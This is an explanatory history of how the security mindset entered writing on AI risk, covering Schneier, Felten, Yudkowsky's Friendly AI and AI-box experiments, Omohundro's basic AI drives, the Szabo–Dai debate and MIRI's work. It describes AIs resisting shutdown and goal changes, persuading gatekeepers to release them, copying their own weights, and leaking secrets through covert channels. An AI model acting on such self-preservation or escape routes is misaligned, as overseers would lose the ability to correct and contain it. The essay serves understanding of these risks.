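# A history of the security mindset in writing about AI risk

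## The security mindset and the four ways it has been applied to AI

The security mindset is the habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail, rather than how to make it work. It comes from computer security, the field that protects computers and their data from attackers. Since 2001, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from that field. At first they compared the builders of an advanced AI, who might overlook its flaws, to programmers who overlook security holes in their software. Later they also used security terms literally, to describe attacks by people on AI systems and attacks by AI systems themselves.

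### Schneier's essay and Felten's addition

Writers on AI usually credit the phrase "security mindset" to Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who explains security to general readers. He may not have coined it. The wiki entry *security mindset* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk, left the phrase's origin open and called him "at least an outspoken advocate".

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) begins with a toy ant farm that Schneier once opened with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

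His other example is SmartWater, a liquid containing a code unique to one owner. Owners paint it on their valuables so that police can trace stolen goods they recover. Schneier joked that a better idea would be to paint his own SmartWater on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. He had first made the joke three years earlier, in *Smart Water* (2005). The plan exploits the assumption that whoever owns the code also owns the object. The product itself would still work, because the liquid would stick and the code would lead to the registered buyer.

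A flaw of this kind need not make a product worthless. *Tagging Technology*, a reply to Schneier's 2005 joke on Princeton University's Freedom to Tinker blog, argued that if nobody can forge the tags, a mark proves that liquid from Schneier's bottle has been near the object. That means little if he lives next door and visited last week, but a good deal if he has no connection with the household and has reported a similar item stolen, and the police find this one in a locked safe. In *SmartWater Works*, Schneier (2008) called his remark "snarky" and passed on a study in which 74 per cent of the offenders interviewed said that a SmartWater sign would put them off a building. He warned that he did not know who had sponsored the study, and a reader answered that the manufacturer had.

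Schneier uses such cases to contrast engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. He writes that the security professionals' way of thinking does not come naturally to most people, and he suspects that it is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Even so, he praises a course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno had undergraduates write security reviews of everyday things. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, asked whether anyone who knew a customer's name could drive off in that customer's car.

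Readers of Schneier's blog disputed the contrast within hours. Several said that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one pointed to *To Engineer Is Human*, Henry Petroski's book on the subject. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood under a building or lightning on a power line, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent person deliberately causes. He also conceded, as defenders of the mindset often do not, that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more likely than malice.

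Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed Schneier's essay the same month in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. He noticed that Schneier had named no terrible consequence of sending ants to a stranger, but a security-minded reader still finds the possibility irritating and remembers it. Felten calls such cases harmless failures, meaning that an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage. He wants designers to remove them anyway, because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

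Felten's example is the email address donotreply@donotreply.com. Companies that did not want customers to answer their automatic messages sent them from this address, although they did not control the domain. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive everything sent there, including returned messages with the original text attached. Some of these contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have predicted that sensitive messages might arrive at the address. They could also have avoided the address without predicting anything, because no good could come of using it. Felten prefers the second approach because it does not depend on the designer being cleverer than everybody else. McGee (2008) had quoted Felten's post by 27 March in *designing with harmless failures in mind*. The post later reached the literature on AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky,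 who used it when distinguishing the security mindset from its easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia.

### Adversaries, faults and searches

An adversary is someone who means to do harm or to get past a protection, so a burglar is an adversary but a hailstorm is not. The definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *adversary* vary in breadth. One lists persons, groups, organizations and governments. Another covers any "entity" that works to defeat the protections on information, which could include a computer program.

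Before choosing a defence, a designer needs a threat model, which is a statement of who or what may attack, what the attacker can do, and why. A cyclist buying a lock makes one when she decides whether to worry about a passer-by or a thief with an angle grinder. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004), in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, argue that designing defences for internet systems must start from a realistic threat model, including an assessment of the adversary's abilities. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, assume an opponent who controls the whole network and can alter any message on it. They defend this extreme-looking assumption as realistic by citing satellite television, where hackers put a personal computer between the decoder and the smartcard and manipulated the traffic.

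Security people also distinguish faults that happen by accident from faults that somebody has looked for. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise on the line changes the text, the checksum no longer matches and Bob notices. But Eve, who wants to change the text on purpose, can calculate a new checksum for her version. To stop her, Alice must calculate the number from both the text and a secret key that only she and Bob share, which makes it a message authentication code.

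Anderson and Needham describe a programmer who has to cope with accidents as programming Murphy's computer, and one who has to cope with a hostile opponent as programming Satan's computer. Their simplest example is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while the mainframe was busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because the bank had failed to tie the PIN to the account number. Ordinary wear on the strip would rarely have exposed this mistake, since damage seldom turns one valid account number into another. Schneier brought the phrase "Satan's computer" to a wider readership in 2001, in his *Foreword to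 Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

A related distinction is between the average case and the worst case. Suppose a student has revised three quarters of a syllabus. If the examiner picks questions at random, the student can expect to answer about three quarters of them. With the same knowledge, she may answer none if the examiner knows what she skipped and asks only about that.

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The dialogue makes the same point with numbers. If a program takes in one kilobyte (8,000 bits) at a time, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has only about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being among them. At a billion random inputs a second, finding the first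 failure would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, vastly longer than the age of the universe. Random testing would therefore find no failures, but someone who understands how the program works may be able to construct a bad input directly.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's security expert says that optimization pressure matters more than hostility. Optimization pressure is a systematic search for outcomes that score well, and it can find rare states that chance would not. For example, thousands of accountants search tax law every year for the lowest lawful bill. Few of them wish the treasury any harm, but together they find loopholes that no careless taxpayer would have stumbled into. The idea is relevant to AI because training a system is a search for whatever scores well, and so is much of what a capable system does afterwards. Security reasoning may therefore apply even where nobody is attacking anything.

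Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A parent who pays a child for each finished book has a small alignment problem if the child then reads only very short ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, write simply of systems "aligned with our goals". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition, counting as misalignment only cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. On this definition, an AI that gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows is wrong is misaligned, while an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. The distinction depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues stretch to include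 a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

### Four uses of security

Writers on AI risk have used these ideas in four ways, and the word "security" can refer to any of them. Each later section indicates which one is meant.

Security as a way of reasoning means judging an AI design by looking for ways it could fail, whether or not anyone attacks it. A designer reasons this way when she asks what would happen if her system improved itself far faster than she expects, then changes the design so that the answer no longer matters. People also reason this way outside AI. One commenter on Felten's post wrote that he models failures as if they were deliberate attacks, even when no intelligent agent causes them, because he finds this the best way to do the job.

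When the AI is the intruder, the safeguards must withstand the AI itself. A company guards against an AI agent by letting it open only the files its task requires and monitoring what it does with them. Shah and colleagues take this defence largely from computer security and describe it as treating the AI as an "untrusted insider", as a bank might treat an employee who has a key to the vault.

When the AI is the target, attackers try to make it misbehave. For example, a jailbreak is user input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

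The AI is an asset to protect when the worry is theft. A rival or foreign government that copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Shah and colleagues propose limiting how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Lin and colleagues include the weights, training data and computing infrastructure among the assets that an adversary may want.

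A single incident can involve more than one use. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would make it both an intruder and stolen property. Protection in one respect also does not always help in another. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is less likely to turn on that user, but it is also more useful to a user who means harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason.

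Authors also disagree about which risks belong to security. Lin and colleagues divide them by intent. They assign unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives and software bugs, to AI safety, and deliberate attacks by hackers, criminals, states or malicious insiders to AI security. Shah and colleagues also sort risks by who has bad intent, but they include the AI among the possible adversaries. The user is the adversary in misuse, the AI is the adversary in misalignment, and mistakes have no adversary. Lin and colleagues therefore treat misalignment as a safety problem, while Shah and colleagues call for security measures against it, though the two papers appeared within a few months of each other.

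### Outline, 2001 to 2026

- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to build an advanced AI that reliably benefits humanity, and rejects an adversarial attitude towards it.
- 2008: Schneier and Felten describe the security mindset, without reference to AI.
- 2012 to 2014: Writers on AI risk treat computer security both as a rival and as a model.
- 2015 to 2017: Yudkowsky applies the security mindset to AI alignment in a series of essays.
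- 2015 to 2022: Machine learning researchers take up, and argue over, descriptions of AI safety that assume something is searching for a system's flaws.
- 2016 to 2023: Researchers try to make trained models behave acceptably on every input, including inputs chosen to cause failure.
- After 2022: Jailbreaks become a practical problem for language models, as does prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.
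- 2022 to 2025: Critics and defenders dispute whether intuitions from security fit trained neural networks. Over roughly the same years AI companies adopt security methods, and governments begin to speak of AI security where they had spoken of AI safety.
- 2026: The *International AI Safety Report* lists threat modelling among the practices for managing AI risk, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In the same year AI agents break into outside computer systems.

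## Creating Friendly AI (2001) and its rejection of the adversarial attitude

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how programmers might build what he called a Friendly AI, one that benefits people and does not harm them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, released the nearly book-length work in June 2001, almost seven years before Schneier's essay on the security mindset. Most of it concerns how an AI's goals should fit together. Section 4.7, "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", is about how programmers should think of the AI while they build it.

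Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite its own program might quickly surpass human intelligence. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such an AI by force. He also argued that people misjudge AIs by picturing them as human, and that Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". Humans resent exploitation and plot against their leaders because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics largely decided who got food and mates. These instincts are complicated products of evolution and would not appear in a computer program by accident. An AI whose design had failed might still kill everyone, but it would not be rebelling against enslavement.

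### Diabolic and golemic readings of a wish

Yudkowsky observed that much of the fiction about rogue AIs follows old stories about wishes. In one, a man asks a djinn for renewed youth and becomes a baby. The djinn knows what he meant but resents taking orders, so it picks a literal reading that ruins the wish. In some stories about golems, the man-made servants of folklore, the golem simply doesn't understand what its master wants. Yudkowsky took two examples from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are paper-thin.

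Yudkowsky explained the difference between diabolic and golemic misreadings of a wish by picturing a space of possible interpretations. The readings that fulfil the spirit of the wish lie close together in the middle, and those that satisfy only its wording are scattered around the edge. In a diabolic misreading, the AI's existing tendencies push it towards the edge. In a golemic misreading, the AI cannot tell better readings from worse ones as a human would, so it lands on a poor one at random. A resentful servant told to clear the table might throw the plates away out of spite, while a simple machine might do it because it cannot tell plates from scraps. Yudkowsky considered most talk of diabolic AIs to be fairy tales, but he allowed that an AI might end up with an unforeseen tendency unlike any human motive, a possibility he returned to in his later writing.

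Yudkowsky thought more careful wording was the wrong remedy for either problem. In his view, far too much of the debate consisted of people drafting wishes with endless exceptions while others thought up ways for an AI to misread them. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry that she will pave it over or spend the rest of her life crossing it, because the mind that forms the wish also carries it out and nobody has to spell out what it means. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to reproduce in the AI whatever had led them to the wish, so that the AI would arrive at the same wish on its own. He called this unity of will. Because the actual programmers would have faults, he wanted the AI to share the will of an idealized, altruistic human.

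### Safeguards and the two kinds of paranoid

Yudkowsky used "adversarial attitude" to mean worrying that an AI might rebel or betray people, as a person might. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", and he thought the adversarial attitude led people to add layers of safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

That conclusion depends on how capable the AI is. Yudkowsky had in mind a system far more intelligent than its guards. In a list of film clichés, he marked as fairly realistic the one where a newborn AI takes over the world's computer networks in five minutes, because humans are so bad at network security. A late safeguard would probably fail against such a system, but it might still limit the damage done by a weaker one, or show the programmers that something had gone wrong while they could still switch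 the system off.

Yudkowsky thought that builders could give up the adversarial attitude without becoming defenceless, provided that each was "a professional paranoid instead of an adversarial paranoid". Both kinds of paranoid take the chance of failure seriously, but an adversarial paranoid imagines an opponent and tries to control it. A professional paranoid expects things to break, and assumes that a Friendly AI which understands the danger will want protection against it too. The precautions are then much like a surgical team's count of its instruments before closing a wound, which nobody takes as an accusation.

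Yudkowsky thought that a programmer could explain to a young AI why it should help build safeguards. Radiation flipping a bit in its memory, or a programming error, could turn it into a mind that it would now regard as unfriendly. He also proposed testing any feature that programmers add to a self-modifying AI by asking whether the AI would put the feature back if someone deleted it. He joked that a programmer who started to think of "controlling" the AI would lose her licence, but he also wanted her to keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" even if all the evidence so far suggested that there were none.

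In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky refused to treat the AI as an intruder, but he still wanted its builders to apply security reasoning by looking for failures and guarding against them. This may surprise readers who come to the subject through later work on containing AI systems and suppose that its founders began by treating AI as an enemy.

### What the argument asks of the builders

A Friendly AI would welcome safeguards because it shares its builders' aims, while an AI with the wrong aims would lack that reason and might see them as obstacles. Cooperative safeguards therefore protect an already Friendly AI from accidents, but they help much less if the builders got its goals wrong at the start.

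Yudkowsky partly anticipated this difficulty. He wanted a Friendly AI to be able to choose between moralities, so that it could find a better account of Friendliness than its programmers had given it. The builders would then not have to get every value right, though they would still have to correctly build the part of the AI that recognizes and corrects mistakes.

One of his worked examples shows how much this requires. An AI starts with a 10 per cent belief that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to affirm the claim nine times in ten if it is true, but only once in 10,000 times if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and the programmers affirm it in 9,000 of those. It is false in the other 90,000, and they affirm it in 9 of those. Their affirmation therefore raises the AI's belief to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9 per cent.

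Almost all of that rise comes from the AI's confidence that its programmers rarely affirm falsehoods. If the AI expected them to affirm the claim nine times in ten whether or not the claim was true, they would affirm it in 81,000 of the worlds where it was false, and the AI's belief would stay at 9,000/90,000.

The AI's confidence in its programmers also rests on what the programmers have told it, which Yudkowsky acknowledged under the heading "An Unfortunate Circularity". He answered that the AI can test how reliable the programmers are, but conceded that if it ever had reason to think their statements worthless, they might be unable to reassure it. Testing is also a more convincing answer for claims about curiosity than for claims about what is good, because an AI cannot check the latter by experiment.

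### The AI-box experiments

Other people made the simpler proposal of keeping the AI on a sealed computer and communicating with it only by text until it had convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the weak point would be the person reading the text. He announced a way of arguing the matter in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 6 July. In its imaginary dialogue, a speaker grants that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but warns that no amount of security on the box will hold a more intelligent one, because "Humans are not secure."

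In the experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

The first two runs had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and secrecy. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may drop out of character and may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute about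 the rules. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, which he described in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). This time people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His stated policy had been to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and could not imagine being persuaded, but he thought these later gatekeepers were merely curious.

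Subscribers to the list objected at once. Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July that the gatekeeper, not the AI, had to announce a release. He added that he only wanted to refute people who said they could not imagine anything an AI could say to change their minds. Hal Finney (2002) made the more useful criticism that outsiders could not judge how committed the gatekeepers had been, and suggested that other people question them in public beforehand. Yudkowsky found the point interesting and said he would suggest it next time.

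Yudkowsky would not publish the conversations. He explained on 9 July that readers would only say they would not have been convinced themselves. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

A single release proves that one confident person was wrong about himself, but five games against chosen opponents are weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would give way. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers would have acted the same way with a real AI and lives at stake. Yudkowsky's two losses show that some people can hold out against him, but not that they could hold out against something much more intelligent. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

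In the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky attacked the box to discourage people from relying on one. This agrees with his 2001 argument, although treating the AI as an intruder may look like a return to the adversarial attitude.

### From unity of will to indifferent optimizers, 2002 to 2008

Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realizing what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. By 2001 he had recognized the problem of Friendly AI, but he had not stopped to solve it first because he did not really believe that humanity could fail. He had even made careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge. In late 2002 he concluded that he should not proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

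The essay does not mention *Creating Friendly AI* by name, and Yudkowsky does not retract what he had written about enmity. He had lost confidence in the builders, himself included, and unity of will had depended on their competence. After that, the builders had to show that a design was safe before anyone ran it.

Some readers thought this impractical. One, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Another thought a robust solution would need mathematical proof down to the hardware, because otherwise an arithmetic overflow might raise the value an AI placed on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

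Yudkowsky's next major statement was a chapter for an academic book on global catastrophes, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky (2006) had already circulated a draft, which opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He still rejected the picture of a hostile machine. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but it could find another use for the atoms in your body. A sufficiently powerful AI could rearrange matter to suit its goal without needing armies or blackmail, and people would die unless that goal took account of them.

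In the chapter, Yudkowsky also explained why designers cannot simply check an AI's plans in advance. Someone who wants a program to play chess better than she does cannot supply its moves, because it would then play no better than her. She has to program it to search for winning moves, without knowing which ones it will find. Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, in which the builders choose the wrong goal, from technical failure, in which the system does not work as they believe it does, perhaps because it behaves differently outside its training conditions.

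In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky used this as an example of technical failure, objecting that such a machine might settle for vast numbers of tiny smiling faces. In a June 2006 exchange that Yudkowsky copied to several mailing lists, Hibbard complained that the example assumed a machine with great general intelligence but an absurd inability to recognize people. Yudkowsky promised a footnote about the disagreement. Hibbard's complaint is reasonable if the machine mistakes a picture for a person, but it has less force if the machine can distinguish the two and its training has still made it value the picture.

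In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky replaced the AI with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, then 1 per cent of the futures with heads survive and 99 per cent of those with tails, so the odds of a fair coin landing tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

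A man in a wheelchair tries to use the pump to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. He cannot give it instructions in English, so he sets it to make a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it makes any future in which he presses the button extremely unlikely. A future in which a burning beam kills him as he reaches for the button still scores well, because he never presses it.

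A golemic servant's mistakes are random, but the pump selects whichever outcome scores highest, so a more powerful pump can find stranger and worse ways to satisfy the same request. It can also get around the safeguard without intending to, because the safeguard detects only whether someone has pressed a button, not whether anyone regrets the result. In 2017 Yudkowsky would turn the general lesson into a rule against running a search that would harm you if it succeeded. In 2007 he concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

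In 2024 he added a note to the essay to correct readers who took it to mean that a superintelligent AI could not understand human values. He had meant that human values are complicated, and that builders must somehow get an AI to want all of that complexity. The note treats this as a separate problem from getting an AI to understand human values. In 2001 he had hoped that an AI which fully understood human judgements about friendly behaviour might make design compromises unnecessary.

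The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro went further than the wish stories by arguing that almost any goal could lead a capable system to resist its designers. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a conference talk, he recalled that the previous speaker, Ron Arkin, had suggested some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines than military robots. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm.

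In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. A system with a goal will tend to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because all of these help it reach the goal. Omohundro warned that, without special precautions, a chess robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

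The robot has the same reason to protect its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, gives the example of someone who tries to make the robot value checkers as well as chess. The robot resists because the change would lead to less chess. Omohundro allowed for rare exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals.

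Omohundro's reasoning exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's 2001 plan. Yudkowsky had argued that selfishness is an evolved trait which an AI would not acquire by accident, but Omohundro's robot protects itself without being selfish in that sense, because it cannot play chess if it is switched off. The goal system in *Creating Friendly AI* works the same way, since its AI seeks to improve itself only because a better AI could do more good. If its highest goal were chess, the same reasoning would lead it to protect itself as Omohundro's robot does. Yudkowsky had also wanted an AI that would restore its own safeguards if someone deleted them, but by Omohundro's argument, an AI with the wrong goal would try just as hard to preserve that goal.

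Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) says he had expected people to accept the problem and start designing safe systems. Instead, members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post on a Utrecht University site, took his paper *The Basic AI Drives* to be about existing kinds of AI, for which the goal would always justify the means. The paper's abstract covers only sufficiently advanced systems whose designers have done nothing to counteract the drives.

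## Computer security as rival and as model, 2012 to 2014

Yudkowsky and MIRI hoped to make an AI safe by getting its goals right. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, dismissed the project. He thought the only useful questions about advanced AI were about computer security. He thought talk of "goals" and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, was vague, impractical and too influenced by human psychology.

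In the LessWrong post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Wei Dai (2012) quoted Szabo's claim and explained why he disagreed. Both men had studied computer science at the University of Washington and come up with similar ideas about digital money. Dai had also once believed security was the best thing to work on.

### Szabo's case for security alone

Szabo's model was symmetric-key cryptography, in which the sender and receiver of a message share one secret key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all. An intelligent attacker would look for a shortcut, but Szabo had in mind ciphers based on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, he argued, no computer can break these ciphers, no matter how clever its software is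 or what goals it has.

Szabo wanted the kind of protection against malicious software that encryption gives against spies. Some researchers he knew believed "virus-safe computing" was achievable. If they were right, a computer's owner would not need to understand an AI's goals, just as a person sending a coded message does not need to understand the character of the spy who intercepts it. Szabo thought the security of property rights mattered most.

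He also distrusted arguments that rest on a small chance of an enormous outcome. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, he noted that someone who simply multiplies probability by payoff should put up to nearly $1 million worth of effort into a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. He warned against movements that ask people to hope or worry on this basis.

### Dai's two reasons for changing his mind

Dai had begun writing Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code, shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He took up cryptography largely to make the world more secure against anything like the Blight, a hostile superhuman power in the novel. He believed Crypto++ was the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library.

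He lost faith in this plan partly because defenders seemed to be losing in every field except cryptography. Szabo had linked to a 2004 technical report on virus-safe computing for Windows XP. Eight years later, Dai observed, malware could still easily infect the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which were written specifically for security, had contained flaws that exposed the computers running them to attack. A cipher is a small piece of mathematics with a single purpose, but an operating system has millions of lines of code, and an attacker may need only one mistake. Dai saw little hope that people could defend their property against intelligences greater than their own.

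His other reason would hold even if programmers stopped making mistakes. He imagined living in an impregnable fortress while an unfriendly AI sent him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument. If the argument led him to replace his goals with the AI's, he was not sure he would still have his property rights, even though nobody had breached the walls. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would then serve the AI while thinking it still served him. Dai could not see how to define "subverted" or "secure" for a person or a robot without referring to goals. He concluded that fully solving security was not very different from solving Friendliness.

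Szabo's comparison with cryptography leaves this problem out. A cipher offers no protection if somebody persuades the owner to hand over the key. Yudkowsky's AI-box games had tested the same weakness. Dai still saw security as relevant. He described Friendly AI as an offensive approach to security, in which a friendly system takes over the world, whereas Szabo's approach was defensive.

### Law, postconditions and vagueness

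Szabo replied briefly in the comments that he now considered computer security and law the two most important things to study. He wrote that law had developed over more than a thousand years and that real people with different values tested it every day. He thought no philosophy invented from scratch could come close to competing with it.

One commenter, a lawyer, objected that legislators are "backdoors" in the law, because a legislature can overturn almost any rule judges make. Another commenter pointed out that financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators, and that the law relies on the loyalty of the people who enforce it. He thought civilian control of the armed forces was a better comparison than ordinary law, since it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong. He allowed that even AGI systems with alien goals might be manageable if people could readily enforce laws on them.

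Szabo also suggested postconditions as a more precise substitute for goals. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For a program that sorts names, one postcondition is that the names come out in alphabetical order. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always checked postconditions and other software ignored the output of any program that violated one.

A machine can check postconditions, but somebody still has to decide what to check. A sorting program that deletes every name satisfies the condition about alphabetical order, because an empty list has nothing out of place. The programmer must add that the output should contain the same names as the input. Stating the missing conditions is easy for a list but much harder for a request such as "cure this patient", a difficulty Yudkowsky had described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

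A later commenter in the thread, apparently Dai, disputed the charge of vagueness by pointing to the history of cryptography. Cryptographers have several formal definitions of "secure", and a scheme can satisfy one of them while attackers still steal information in ways its designer did not foresee. This remained true after hundreds of researchers had worked on the problem for decades, whereas the study of AGI goals had barely begun. The commenter asked why anyone should call AGI goals hopelessly vague if they would not have said the same of cryptographic security in 1980.

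Szabo never really took up that comparison. He complained that people were reading him carelessly and said he would stop posting in the thread, but he did answer when Dai listed the questions Szabo had left open. He thought that, on the evidence, the chance of AGI arriving before specialized programs had filled all its economic roles could not be distinguished from an arbitrarily low probability. He refused to put a number on the prospects for security against malware, but said it was at least a clearly stated aim for which people could gather evidence. He said that whether the word "goal" was too vague depended on how formally someone stated the goal and whether anyone could measure progress towards it.

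Another reader warned that a Friendly AI would stay friendly only until a human worked out how to abuse it. Someone, again apparently Dai, replied that such an AI should be able to find and fix its own low-level bugs, such as errors in its processor's design. Its high-level vulnerabilities would remain, and he thought these were hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness.

### Schneier's phrase on MIRI's blog

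Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, borrowed a habit of thought from computer security. In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, written for MIRI in 2013, he quoted Schneier's 2008 essay and applied it to the literature on machine ethics and AGI safety. He complained that people in this field often seemed to ask how a solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail.

His example concerned an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Somebody had suggested that an AI would be safe if it was merely very good at prediction and gave people written answers that it predicted would achieve their stated goals. Viliam Bur, a LessWrong user, imagined a patient asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle replies that he will certainly die soon, and that its report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that he will then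 kill himself, which would fully achieve the stated goal by getting rid of the disease at no cost.

The proposal fails because the oracle chooses its answer based on what will happen after somebody reads it, so the answer is an action. Limiting the oracle to text does not prevent harm when a person acts on that text. The oracle doesn't have to be hostile or mistaken about the world. The better it predicts the patient's reaction, the more reliably it can find an answer like this one. The designer could require that the patient survive, but, as with the Outcome Pump, that would rule out only one bad outcome.

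Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI looked for the security mindset in people it might hire or work with. Such researchers ask whether they can break a result, and why a formal definition might fail to capture what people care about. He added that there was no sense in "being infinitely skeptical" of results that might help, and that people had to think in probabilities. A determined critic can nearly always imagine some failure, so a researcher who treated each one as decisive would reject every design. Muehlhauser did not say how likely a failure had to be before it should count against a proposal.

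### Engineers and the precedent of covert channels

In 2013 and 2014 MIRI also interviewed engineers who worked on computer security and on high-assurance systems, whose makers need strong evidence that the systems will not fail. The interviewees included Gerwin Klein, who had led the mathematical verification of a small operating-system kernel, and Roger Schell, a veteran of computer security research for the US government. In an August 2014 post, MIRI cited Klein's view that anything that makes a system easier for people to think about also helps them verify it. The post also cited Schell's examples of successful long-term security research and his reasons why such research was uncommon.

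MIRI asked whether anyone could do useful safety work on AGI decades before it existed, and offered covert channels as a precedent. A covert channel passes information through a part of a computer that nobody designed for communication. Suppose a program can read a secret key but cannot send messages. It can keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0, while a second program times its own work to see whether the processor is busy. At ten bits a second, a 256-bit key would leak in about 26 seconds. According to MIRI, researchers had studied covert channels successfully decades before anyone saw them in use.

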